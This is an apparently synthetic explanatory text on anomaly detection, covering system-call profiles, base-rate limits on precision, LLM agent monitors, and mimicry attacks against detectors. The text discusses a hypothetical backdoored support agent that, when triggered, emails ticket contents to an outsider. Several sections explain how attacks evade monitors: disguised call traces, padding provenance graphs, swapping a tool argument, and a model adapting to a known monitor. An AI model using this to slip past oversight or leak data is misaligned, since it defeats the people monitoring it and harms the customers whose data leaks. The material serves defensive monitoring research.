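It is hard to infer a good automaton from the order of calls alone. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* describes two methods that also use the program's code. The first records where in the code each call comes from and uses these locations as the automaton's states. It produced a stable profile about ten times faster than storing short sequences did. The second derives the possible paths from the code without running it. This eliminates false alarms but also accepts legal paths that are almost never used, so an attacker who finds debugging access left on by mistake can use it without raising an alarm.

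### How much did the choice of algorithm matter?

Warrender and colleagues compared stide, t-stide, RIPPER and hidden Markov models on the same traces. For each method, they chose a threshold that detected over 95% of intrusions on average. Stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov models each detected 96.9% and missed two traces, both from the doctored `login` program. RIPPER detected 95.3% and missed three.

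They then compared false alarms on the six sets of normal data that were large enough. T-stide was consistently the worst. One reason is that a few sequences can dominate a long trace and make other normal sequences look rare. In a two-day recording of the screen-locking program `xlock`, most of the data was the same five calls repeated. None of the other three methods was best on every program. Hidden Markov models had the best average accuracy, but training one on the largest dataset took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the other methods.

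The choice of program made a much bigger difference. A single method's false alarm rates varied by orders of magnitude across programs. `sendmail` and the UNM recordings of `lpr` had the highest rates, even though `sendmail` had the largest training set. Warrender and colleagues attributed this to `sendmail` being more complicated and to the UNM data covering fifteen months, which gave users and network settings more time to change.

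The exact ranking of the methods deserves little weight, because most programs had only one kind of attack and the scoring favored hidden Markov models. A single misplaced call can produce several mismatches in overlapping windows, but usually only one in a model that scores each call separately. Results differed between programs by more than these problems can explain. Warrender and colleagues concluded that what a detector records probably matters more than how it analyzes the record. For an agent, this suggests deciding what to log (tool names alone, or parameters and results too) before choosing an algorithm.

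The choice of algorithm can matter more when training data is scarce. Michael and Ghosh tested short-sequence matching against their automaton and a statistical detector similar to a Markov chain, mostly on data from a simulated computer network. They set each detector to catch every attack that had left evidence in the logs, then compared how many harmless user sessions raised false alarms. With all the training data, sequence matching did slightly better than the other two. With a random 5% of the training data, it raised false alarms on over 30% of harmless sessions, while the statistical detector did so on less than 3%.

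This result probably arose partly because the statistical detector ignored any context it had not seen in training, whereas sequence matching treats everything unfamiliar as suspicious. It also depended on how varied the data was. When Michael and Ghosh trained only on seven weeks of data from the simulated network, sequence matching did better than the statistical detector despite having less data. How many sessions a defender needs therefore depends on how varied normal behavior is.

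### Why programs suited the method

A program's complete trace rarely repeats exactly, but its short sequences do. When `lpr` prints a document, it alternates between `read` and `write`, and a longer document mainly adds repetitions. Sliding a six-call window over this loop produces only two distinct sequences, one starting with `read` and one with `write`, regardless of the document's length.

Forrest and colleagues attribute this regularity to the fixed positions of system calls in a program's code. Branches and function calls can change the overall order of the calls, but they leave most short sequences intact. The `sendmail` profile used 53 different system calls, which could form about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ sequences of length ten, but all the test messages together produced only 1,318 of them.

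This leaves many ways for an attack to differ from normal behavior. In ordinary runs of six other programs, including `ls` and `ftp`, between 57% and 99% of the ten-call windows were absent from the `sendmail` profile. An attacker who takes over `sendmail` and makes it do another program's work is therefore likely to stand out.

The method also misses attacks that don't disturb the order of calls. For example, a privileged program may create a file and restrict access to it a moment later, which gives an attacker a brief chance to take the file. If the program doesn't detect this, it makes its usual calls and the trace looks normal.

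## Why do false alarms decide whether a detector is usable?

A detector that catches every attack can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Harmless activity usually outnumbers attacks by so much that even a tiny false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. In the earlier table of 1,000 sessions, where 2% of sessions misbehaved, a 5% false alarm rate gave a precision of 27%. Attacks are probably much rarer than 2% on most systems.

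### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Let $I$ mean that a case is misbehavior and $A$ that the detector raises an alarm. The base rate is then $P(I)$, the detection rate is $P(A \mid I)$ and the false alarm rate is $P(A \mid \neg I)$. Bayes' theorem gives the precision as

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

When misbehavior is rare, $P(\neg I)$ is almost 1, so more than half of the alarms are real only if the false alarm rate is lower than the base rate times the detection rate.

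Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to a small Unix network with a few dozen computers and users. He assumed that it logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which affects ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. He grouped the records into blocks of ten, which gives the detector 100,000 cases a day to judge:

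| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if it detects every attack | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Missing 30% of the attacks lowers precision in the top row from 67% to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate tenfold instead lowers it to 17%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognizes attacks.

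The same formula shows that when the detector raises no alarm, it is almost always right, because nearly every case is harmless. This is little evidence that the detector works, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also be right 99.998% of the time.

### Which cases to count

The attack rate in this example is a guess. Axelsson took ten records per attack from an earlier study of the traces intrusions left in system logs, but he called the probabilities subjective and said that future work should measure them. A lower attack rate would strengthen his argument. With one attack a month instead of two a day, the table's best-case precision would fall from 67% to about 3%.

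Axelsson's choice of unit is more open to question. In a longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records. He also noted that someone using a stolen account may leave many more records, which gives a detector more chances to detect the misuse.

*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, by McHugh, reports a related objection from critics. A detector can first discard traffic that couldn't contain the attack it looks for, such as network packets of the wrong type. It then judges far fewer cases, so a higher false alarm rate per case is acceptable. McHugh partly accepts this and thinks such filtering can be almost perfectly accurate, but he takes it as a reason to be explicit about units. DARPA, the US defense research agency, had set a goal of a 0.1% false alarm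 rate, and McHugh replied that it was up to the agency to specify "0.1% of what".

The `lpr` experiments show how much the unit matters. Their false alarm rate, about one per 100 print jobs, was a thousand times Axelsson's target, yet it produced only two alarms a day, which an administrator could easily check. But if a real attack came once a year, the administrator would check about 730 false alarms for each real one. A larger unit can make the daily workload manageable, but it doesn't remove the base-rate problem.

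Counting false alarms per day has a weakness too, because the count depends on how busy the system is. McHugh points out that testers could get any count they wanted by altering the timestamps in the test data. He estimates that the detectors in DARPA's tests might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day on a network with realistic traffic.

### How false alarms add up over a session

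The earlier calculation for the SilentCall monitor, which judged every tool call, is one case of a general formula. If each check has a false alarm rate of $q$ and errors are independent, a harmless session of $n$ steps raises at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ = 0.1% and 200 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session is about 18%. A company that stopped a session at the first alarm would interrupt nearly one harmless session in five. To interrupt only 1% of them, the company would need a detector with a false alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

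False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, because a session with one odd step often has several. This clustering somewhat reduces the share of harmless sessions with a false alarm. The average stays at 0.2 false alarms per session, but if every affected session had ten, only 2% of harmless sessions would be affected. The share can never exceed $nq$, which is 20% here, so the independent case is close to the worst case.

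Long sessions make sleeper behavior especially hard to detect because the monitor may have to raise no alarms through hundreds of harmless steps and then react to a single bad one. An attack spread over many steps gives the monitor more chances to catch it, but the support agent can carry out its attack with one email.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid the problem of accumulation by setting a limit for the whole sequence. Their monitor receives a safety score $s_t$ at each step from another model, where lower means less safe, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. They define the false alarm risk as

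$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } s_t < \lambda \mid \text{the sequence is safe})$$

A sequence sets off an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below $\lambda$. To choose the threshold, a defender can therefore collect $n$ harmless sessions and record the lowest score in each. The scores within a session can depend on each other in any way, because the method counts sessions instead of steps. For a chosen limit $\epsilon$, the defender uses the highest threshold that satisfies

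$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of the $n$ sessions that would have set off an alarm. With 999 harmless sessions and a limit of 1%, at most nine of them may do so.

This keeps the risk below $\epsilon$ on average over the possible sets of calibration sessions. A stricter version keeps it below $\epsilon$ for all but a chosen small fraction of those sets, but it needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Even the first version needs a lot of data when $\epsilon$ is small, because the term $1/(n+1)$ remains when no session sets off an alarm. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 harmless sessions.

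In tests on math solutions and on multi-turn conversations with people trying to provoke harmful replies, both versions kept false alarms within their limits. How many failures they caught depended on the scores. On the conversations, scores from Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, always caught less than 80% of the failures. On the math problems, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, scores from a model trained to check each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the solving model's own confidence caught only about half.

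Those limits are far too loose for rare misbehavior. If 1 session in 10,000 misbehaves and a monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, only 0.2% of its alarms are correct, even if it catches every misbehaving session. The guarantee also holds only if the calibration sessions come from the same distribution as the sessions the monitor is later used on. Drift can break this condition, and calibration sessions that all end by the eighth turn provide no guarantee for longer ones. A limit on false alarms also doesn't ensure detection, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it.

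### Alarms that come before the misbehavior

A false alarm can also be mistaken for a successful detection. Suppose a monitor flags the support agent on turn three for no good reason, and the agent sends the forbidden email on turn nine. If the tester only checks whether each misbehaving session raised an alarm, they will count this session as caught.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two cases. They collected 127 patterns of misbehavior from observations of deployed coding agents, catalogs of known attacks and databases of AI incidents. The patterns fall into six categories, including stealing data, gaining extra privileges and installing hidden access for later. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote traces of 3 to 20 steps in which a coding agent carries out a task. In the matched sets, each misbehaving trace is paired with a harmless one for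 the same task, and a label marks the step where the misbehavior begins. The researchers gave the model writing each misbehaving trace that step number in advance, so these traces resemble those of an agent triggered by turn number.

The full dataset has 9,429 traces. The main results come from 216 of them, half misbehaving, which the researchers based on incident patterns they had not used during development. Let $s_r$ be the first misbehaving step and $s_d$ the step of the first alarm. The early intervention rate is the share of detected misbehaving traces in which

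$$s_r \leq s_d \leq s_r + 3$$

An alarm before the misbehavior earns no credit. All the rates below are per trace, and a negative delay means that the first alarm came too early on average:

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard (847 text patterns) | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 |
| ConstraintGuard (23 kinds of rules) | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 |
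| LLMJudge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 |
| HybridGuard (patterns, then LLM if unsure) | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 |

StaticGuard seems to catch most misbehavior, but its first alarm usually came while the agent was still working properly. Raising an alarm at a random step would have given an early intervention rate of 24%, slightly higher than StaticGuard's. Multiplying the detection rate by the early intervention rate gives the share of misbehaving traces whose first alarm came within the right window, which is only about 20% for StaticGuard and about 85% for LLMJudge.

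Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, which is a strong claim to base on two sets of rules. The measure is still valuable for any session-level test of sleeper behavior, where a detector that raises many false alarms can appear to have a high detection rate.

LLMJudge did much better. It reads each proposed step before the agent carries it out, along with the five steps before it. The researchers calculated its precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of misbehaving traces in their large test set, and got 0.60. They call this base rate conservative because other agent benchmarks report higher failure rates. But those benchmarks include tests designed to provoke failures, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The same formula gives very different results for rarer misbehavior, both for LLMJudge and for a version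 that uses OpenAI's o4-mini, which had a detection rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%:

| Base rate | Precision with GPT-4.1-mini | Precision with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would go through nearly 600 of the GPT-4.1-mini monitor's alarms for each real one.

These false alarm rates are also uncertain. The 5.6% comes from six false alarms on 108 harmless traces, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 12%. The o4-mini figure comes from a single false alarm. On a larger set of 1,278 traces, LLMJudge's detection rate was only 62%, and its false alarm rate was 36.4%, about twice StaticGuard's 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger set's harmless traces, which came from the templates they had used to develop the text patterns.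 They argue that this made the traces too easy for StaticGuard and too hard for LLMJudge.

If that is right, the choice of harmless examples changed LLMJudge's false alarm rate more than sixfold. With the figures from the larger set, its precision at the 8.1% base rate would be 13% instead of 60%. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own agents' sessions. On the larger set, LLMJudge's early intervention rate also fell from 68% for misbehavior that began in the first quarter of a trace to 49% for misbehavior that began in the last quarter.

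### How many alarms can people handle?

There is little direct evidence on how much precision security analysts need. Axelsson found no experiments on the question, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. He also cited an old rule from physical security that intruders should defeat an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react. If analysts behave similarly, frequent false alarms also lower the real detection rate, because they lead analysts to ignore some true alarms.

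Another way to set a requirement is to limit alarms to the number people have time for. The laboratory that ran DARPA's tests used a limit of 100 a day. McHugh calculated that with a million cases a day, up to five of them real attacks, this limit requires a false alarm rate of at most 0.0095%.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used a budget of ten false alarms a day to compare eleven families of detection methods. The test took place in a simulated technology company with 200 employees, about 415,000 log events a day and 26 types of attack. For each method, Canale ranked the alarms from most to least suspicious and counted the attacks found before false alarms exceeded the budget. Some of the results were:

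| Method | False alarms per day at its normal setting | Attacks found at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short event sequences | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules with exceptions learned from harmless activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, one account or device at a time | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Combined signals, shared between linked accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

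The sequence detector is closely related to stide. It flags an event that is not among the likely successors of the previous two events from the same person, device or program. Its 14,000 false alarms amount to about 3.4 per 100 events, but the budget allows only about 1 per 41,500. That limit is within a factor of three of the one Axelsson calculated 27 years earlier. The detector found only a small share of the attacks within the budget, which shows that harmless sequences often looked at least as unusual as the attacks.

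A fixed budget also becomes harder to meet as an organization grows. When Canale multiplied the number of people and the amount of traffic by ten, one of the better methods found only 32% of attacks within the budget, down from 62%.

The absolute results are probably too optimistic. The simulation had about 35 attacks a day, more than the ten false alarms a day that the budget allowed. In a company with one attack a month, the same budget would produce about 300 false alarms for each attack. Canale also used the correct answers to choose each method's best threshold. With thresholds fixed in advance, the better methods found about as many attacks but exceeded the budget in two to four of seven new simulations. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks staged by a team of testers, only one alarm found any of the attacks, even with a budget of 100 false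 alarms a day.

### Combining independent evidence

One reply to Axelsson's argument is that no single detector has to be accurate enough by itself. Bayes' theorem has a convenient form for this. If two detectors both raise an alarm and their errors are independent, then

$$\frac{P(I \mid A_1, A_2)}{P(\neg I \mid A_1, A_2)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\neg I)} \cdot \frac{P(A_1 \mid I)}{P(A_1 \mid \neg I)} \cdot \frac{P(A_2 \mid I)}{P(A_2 \mid \neg I)}$$

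An alarm from a detector multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the detector's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. For LLMJudge, this is 95.4% divided by 5.6%, or about 17. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one such detector has a precision of 0.2%. If several such detectors made errors independently, requiring two to agree would raise precision to 2.8%, three to 33% and four to 89%. Requiring all four to agree would still catch 83% of misbehavior.

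Detectors whose errors are independent are hard to find. Two LLMs that read the same transcript will probably be misled by many of the same harmless sessions. If the second detector wrongly flags half of the harmless sessions that the first one wrongly flagged, it roughly doubles the odds instead of multiplying them by 17, and the precision of the pair is only 0.3%. A detector that reads a record of tool calls and one that reads a separate log from the email server might make a better pair, because an oddity in one record need not appear in the other.

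Canale tested a practical way of combining weak signals. Each account or device has a risk $r$ between 0 and 1, and a new signal with weight $w$ changes it to

$$1 - (1 - r)(1 - w)$$

In the better-performing version, the weight is $w = s/(1 + f/10)$, where $s$ is the signal's own score and $f$ is how many times a day the rule behind it fires. A rule that fires 90 times a day therefore counts for a tenth of its score. The risk halves every six hours, so older signals count for less. The method found 49% of attacks within the budget with the discount for common signals, compared with 10% without it.

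With the same signals and the same budget, combining evidence from linked accounts and devices raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% when the attacks crossed several systems. For attacks that stayed within one system, the share rose only from 63% to 66%. The support agent's email might leave evidence in only one place, and then there would be little to combine.

An LLM can also review the alarms before people see them. In one two-day simulation, Canale found that this cut false alarms from 33 a day to about three. However, the reviewing models dismissed all the alarms for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Sending the riskiest alarms straight to analysts reduced these losses. With this safeguard, a pipeline using Google's Gemini 4 lost no detected attacks in three simulations and four in the next three, with about six false alarms a day.

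### Making a false alarm cheaper

A company can also accept that false alarms will happen and make them less harmful. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, argued that no anomaly detector can eliminate false alarms. One reason they gave, besides new legitimate activity and drift, is that the same action can be legitimate when an administrator does it and an attack when someone else does. So their system, pH, slows a suspicious program down instead of immediately stopping it.

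pH is an extension of the Linux operating system that profiles every program using lookahead pairs. It counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were anomalous. If this number, $c$, is above zero, pH delays each further call by

$$2^c \times \text{a scaling factor}$$

so each recent anomaly doubles the delay. At the setting Somayaji and Forrest used in their tests, one anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds, which a user may not notice. Four anomalies delay it by 0.64 seconds, and ten by 41 seconds. An isolated false alarm costs little, while a burst of anomalies effectively halts the program. If the program behaves normally for long enough, the delay disappears.

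The researchers tested pH on three attacks. One exploited a Linux flaw through `sendmail` and caused 47 anomalies in a single process. The resulting delays lasted at least two hours, which effectively stopped the attack. The other two attacks, which used a hidden password in a remote-login program and overwrote part of the same program's memory, caused only five and four anomalies, and delays alone did not keep the attacker out. pH stopped both when the researchers added a harsher response that prevented a program with recent anomalies from launching another program.

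Even mild responses caused trouble in everyday use. Small programs such as a desktop clock quickly developed a regular pattern of behavior, so pH delayed them when a user did something new, and users had to tell pH several times to accept the change. Delaying the program that controls the display could freeze a user's whole session. Somayaji and Forrest also warn that an attacker could provoke harmless anomalies to slow a program down.

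The support agent's case is most like the attacks that pH failed to stop by delay alone. The forbidden email is one tool call, and a 0.08-second delay would not prevent it. For an agent, the response should probably depend on how much harm the action could do as well as the number of anomalies. The software around the agent could let an unusual `read_ticket` call proceed but hold an unusual `send_email` call until a slower, more accurate monitor has checked it.

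At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a harmless session of 200 steps would have 0.2 such holds on average. If each check took ten seconds, the average delay would be two seconds per session. Stopping the session at each alarm would instead interrupt up to 18% of harmless sessions. But if a person had to do the second check, 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 2,000 reviews, and analysts' limited attention would again be a constraint.

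## Can an attack be disguised as normal behavior?

In a mimicry attack, the attacker looks for a harmful trace that the detector accepts as normal. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduces a test for whether such a trace exists for a particular detector and attack.

### The overlap test

Let $\Sigma$ be the set of possible events and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all traces made from them. The test compares two sets of traces:

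$$A = \{T \in \Sigma^* : \text{the detector raises no alarm on } T\}$$

$$M = \{T \in \Sigma^* : T \text{ achieves the attacker's goal}\}$$

Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets overlap, that is, when $A \cap M \neq \emptyset$.

Both sets can be infinite, so a computer can't compare them trace by trace, but it can still find the answer if a finite automaton describes each set. For stide with a window of six, the last five calls determine which calls may come next, so each state of the automaton for $A$ is a run of five calls. Each stored sequence is a transition from the state for its first five calls to the state for its last five. In the automaton for $M$, the state represents how many steps of the attack are complete, and calls that don't affect the attack leave it unchanged.

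The computer then runs the two automata together. Each combined state is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and an event is possible only if both automata allow it. Because the number of pairs is finite, a search will either reach a pair in which the attack is complete and no alarm has been raised, or run out of pairs, which proves that no trace can complete the attack without raising an alarm.

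Suppose the support agent's detector uses a window of two and has learned that calls repeat in the order `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`. The attacker wants the agent to read a ticket and then email its contents. If $M$ contains only the direct route, the search fails after `read_ticket`, because the attack requires `send_email` next and the profile allows only `write_summary`. If $M$ also includes the route with a summary in between, the search finds that route, which is identical to the agent's normal routine. An empty overlap therefore rules out only the versions of an attack that $M$ includes.

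The test can also handle alarm thresholds. Wagner and Soto showed how to model a detector that counts mismatches among the last 20 windows, although this can multiply the number of states by 60,460. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also enlarges $A$, which gives the attacker more sequences to choose from.

Defenders can run the same search before they deploy a detector. Wagner and Soto recommended that anyone who proposes a new detector analyze how well it resists evasion, since catching today's attacks is little evidence that it will catch attackers who adapt.

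### A disguised attack on a file server

Wagner and Soto tried the test on pH, the system described above that slows down suspicious programs. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from a file-transfer server and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server. They then searched for a version of the attack that would cause no mismatches.

The first search allowed harmless extra calls between the attack's steps, but it found no overlap because three of the attack's calls never appeared in any trace the profile would accept. Wagner and Soto changed the attack to avoid those calls. Instead of opening an interactive session, it would add an administrator account for the intruder, which does similar harm. This time the search found an accepted trace of about 135 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack.

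As a check, they ran the trace through stide, which is stricter than pH, and found no mismatches. Changing the alarm threshold would therefore not have helped, and pH would not have delayed the program. Each search took less than a second, but finding the trace took a few hours of trial and error.

The experiment showed that the risk exists but not how large it is. Wagner and Soto tested one attack on one program and never ran the disguised version against a live system. They also assumed that an attacker could predict most of the target's profile, because the same software should behave similarly on different machines. The large differences between the MIT and UNM profiles of `lpr` cast some doubt on this, but an attacker needs to know only enough of the profile to build one accepted trace.

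Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, argued that researchers had come to give mimicry too much weight relative to false alarms and the range of attacks a detector can catch. This kind of mimicry requires an attacker who can make the program run code of their choosing. By Inoue and Somayaji's count, only one of the attacks in the original 1996 experiments reasonably allowed this. Most of the others exploited coding errors or dangerous features, so the program's own code determined most of the calls. Inoue and Somayaji also warned that defending against mimicry by recording more detail about each event requires more training data and tends to raise more false alarms.

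### Checking the arguments

The most direct defense against mimicry is to examine the arguments of each call, the parameters the program passes to the operating system. A detector that records only the name `open` cannot distinguish opening a program library from opening the password file.

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that ignores order and judges each call by its arguments. It learns the usual length of a text argument, its mix of characters and its structure, and whether a value comes from a small fixed set. For length, it computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ during training and gives a longer-than-average argument of length $l$ the score

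$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

This is an upper bound on the probability that a length would be further from the mean than the observed one. If file names average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 5, a name of 120 characters scores 25/10,000, or 0.25%. The detector combines the scores into a probability that the call is anomalous and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds 50%.

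On recordings from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 evaluation, the argument detector caught all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms. A detector based on short call sequences missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. All 25 attacks fed a program more data than it had room for, which suits a detector that looks for long or oddly structured text. Mutz and colleagues left out attacks that exploited an administrator's mistakes to read secret information, because these leak data through "normal" but unintended use of the system. The support agent's forbidden email is closer to the excluded attacks than to the 25 in the test.

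Mutz and colleagues also tested an undisguised attack on the file server from Wagner and Soto's experiment. Their detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because a command to run another program contained binary data. They argued that rearranging the calls would not hide these anomalies, since the detector checks each call separately. But they did not test a disguised version, and Wagner and Soto's altered attack no longer used that kind of call after the break-in. Mutz and colleagues' argument therefore depends on their statement that the break-in itself needs at least one of the flagged calls.

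An attacker can also imitate normal arguments. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested combining their detector with one that checks order, so that an attacker would have to fool both.

### Looking inside the program

A detector can also check which part of the program made a system call. When one function calls another, the computer stores a return address, which is the place in the program where it will continue afterward. The stored addresses show the chain of functions that led to the system call. Without them, a detector may fail to distinguish two routes through the program that include the same call, and accept a trace that starts on one route and finishes on the other.

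Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much this information helps. They took an attack similar to Wagner and Soto's and searched exhaustively for the shortest accepted trace that contained its steps. The length of this trace is a finer measure of a detector's strength than whether such a trace exists.

For one version of the Apache web server, the attack itself needed six calls. The shortest disguised attack took 28 calls when the detector checked return addresses and stored one previous call, and no disguise was possible when it stored two. Collecting the addresses increased the running time of a demanding task by just under 6%.

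The addresses are stored in the program's own memory, where an attacker who has taken over the program can forge them. Gao and colleagues forged the addresses in a small test program and defeated a version of the defense written by the researchers who had proposed it. The defense still makes an attack harder, because the attacker's code has to carry the false addresses. For one file server, these took up several kilobytes in some configurations, which may be more than the attacker has room for.

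Gao and colleagues assumed that their training data covered all normal behavior, so they didn't measure the effect on false alarms, the drawback Inoue and Somayaji warned about. Mutz, Robertson and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls*, later combined the two defenses by judging a call's arguments according to where in the program the call came from.

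### Graphs of system activity

Later detectors replaced the single sequence with a provenance graph, which links programs, files and network connections when one acts on another. In principle, a detector can use the graph to trace a suspicious file back to the web page that started the attack, even if thousands of unrelated events came in between. This should make an attack harder to disguise, because an attacker who adds events still can't remove the link to the original break-in.

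In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues showed that attackers could fool these detectors too. They tested five designs, three of which they had to rebuild. The attacker left the attack unchanged and added copies of harmless activity around it. In the main tests, every attack escaped detection once the attacker added enough copies.

The disguise worked because the detectors cut the graph into small pieces, which lost the link to the break-in. Most then summarized the pieces together, so the harmless ones outweighed the malicious ones. The amount of padding needed varied widely by detector. StreamSpot missed all the attacks after the attacker added 300,000 events, about as many as in an entire harmless recording. ProvDetector judged a recording by its 20 rarest chains of events, and adding 9,000 events filled most of those places with rare but harmless chains.

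These results came mostly from 100 recordings of a single attack, and the attacker usually had access to the system's logs. Goyal and colleagues also tested three of the detectors live. An attacker who could read the logs evaded all three. An attacker who knew only which browser the victim used also set off no alarms. The researchers counted that case as a partial success because some of the padding appeared among ProvDetector's 20 most suspicious chains.

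Goyal and colleagues suggested judging individual programs and files instead of the whole graph, so that padding in one place would not hide an anomaly in another. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) report that disguises that use only common events are less effective against newer detectors that work this way. *MirGuard* (2025) proposes another graph detector designed to resist manipulation.

### Does a triggered model need a disguise?

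Wagner and Soto's attacker had to hide eight calls among about 127 others. A triggered model already produces normal calls because it is still doing the user's work. The support agent can keep its usual order of calls and change only the email's recipient. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* includes a similar substitution in its threat model, where an attacker replaces a legitimate argument, such as a file path, with a harmful one.

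If the detector records only tool names, the harmful turn and a harmless one produce the same trace, so the detector has to accept both or reject both. Its detection rate for this payload therefore equals its false alarm rate for harmless sessions with that trace, and a better algorithm can't change this.

Recording the recipient's address helps only if the agent's job makes recipients predictable. An outsider's address is unusual for an agent that writes to a fixed list of colleagues. But if the agent writes to new customers every day, the profile has to accept unfamiliar addresses or raise constant false alarms. The company could instead record whether the recipient is the customer named on the ticket, which would distinguish the forbidden email from an ordinary one even when both addresses are new.

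The other defenses transfer less well. Return addresses can show that foreign code is making the calls, but a triggered model contains no foreign code. The same model sends the forbidden email and every legitimate one through the same software. Any detector that averages over a whole session is also weaker against late triggers, because the earlier turns act as padding. Suppose the forbidden email has an anomaly score of 1 and every other call scores 0. With three calls per turn, the session's average at the end of the turn containing the email is 0.33 if that is the first turn but only 0.04 if it is the ninth.

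A planted payload is harder to adapt to a particular detector than a human intruder's attack. Wagner and Soto's attacker could study the detector and change the attack until it passed. Someone who plants a backdoor in a published model has to choose the payload during training, usually without knowing which tools a company will connect or what its agents normally do. If the payload skips a step that the company's agent always takes, such as the summary, it will stand out.

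The hidden password that Somayaji and Forrest tested on pH is a close parallel. As Inoue and Somayaji point out, the back door's code was already in the program when pH learned its profile. pH still detected its use, though faintly, with only five anomalies, because nobody had used the back door during training. A profile built from a suspect model's untriggered sessions could detect an unusual payload for the same reason.

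An attacker can reduce this disadvantage by choosing a payload that is ordinary in most workplaces, such as sending one email. A capable model might remove the disadvantage altogether by adapting its behavior to a monitor it knows about.

A company can run the overlap test on its own agent without knowing the trigger, because $M$ describes only the outcome the company wants to prevent. Suppose it divides `send_email` into emails to the ticket's customer and emails to anyone else. The agent then has four kinds of event, and a detector with a window of six has at most $4^5 = 1{,}024$ states, few enough to search almost instantly. If the search finds an accepted trace that ends with an email to someone else, the company can't rely on the profile to stop the leak, and it can add an approval step for such emails before deploying the agent.

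## What does a profile of normal behavior miss, and did neural models change that?

A detector can miss an attack that nobody has tried to disguise. One reason is the length of its window.

### New sequences longer than the window

Suppose the company changes the support agent's job. The agent may now summarize a ticket for the company's files, and it may summarize a page of the product manual and email that summary to a customer. It should never email a summary of a ticket. Its harmless traces look like this:

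- `read_ticket, write_summary`
- `read_manual, write_summary, send_email`

On the ninth turn, the agent runs `read_ticket, write_summary, send_email`. With a window of two, stide detects no anomaly, because both pairs of neighboring calls occur in the harmless traces. With a window of three, it can raise an alarm, because the full sequence does not occur in those traces.

In *Why 6?* (2002), Tan and Maxion named this kind of sequence a minimal foreign sequence. It is foreign because it never occurred in the training data, and minimal because every shorter run of events inside it did. Stide can detect one only if its window is at least as long as the sequence.

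Tan and Maxion used minimal foreign sequences to explain why Hofmeyr and colleagues had needed a window of at least six calls to detect every attack. Many later researchers adopted that number, although another group found that two was enough on its own data. Tan and Maxion went back to the original traces and listed the minimal foreign sequences in eleven abnormal runs of `sendmail`. Ten runs contained one of length two. The exception was a run of the mail-alias attack, and it alone required a window of six, because its only minimal foreign sequence was `fork, connect, close, close, connect, open`.

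That trace would be hard to detect even with the recommended window of six, which covers the whole sequence only once and so produces a single mismatch. A detector with a threshold of six mismatches, which Warrender and colleagues used in one comparison, would need a window of 11.

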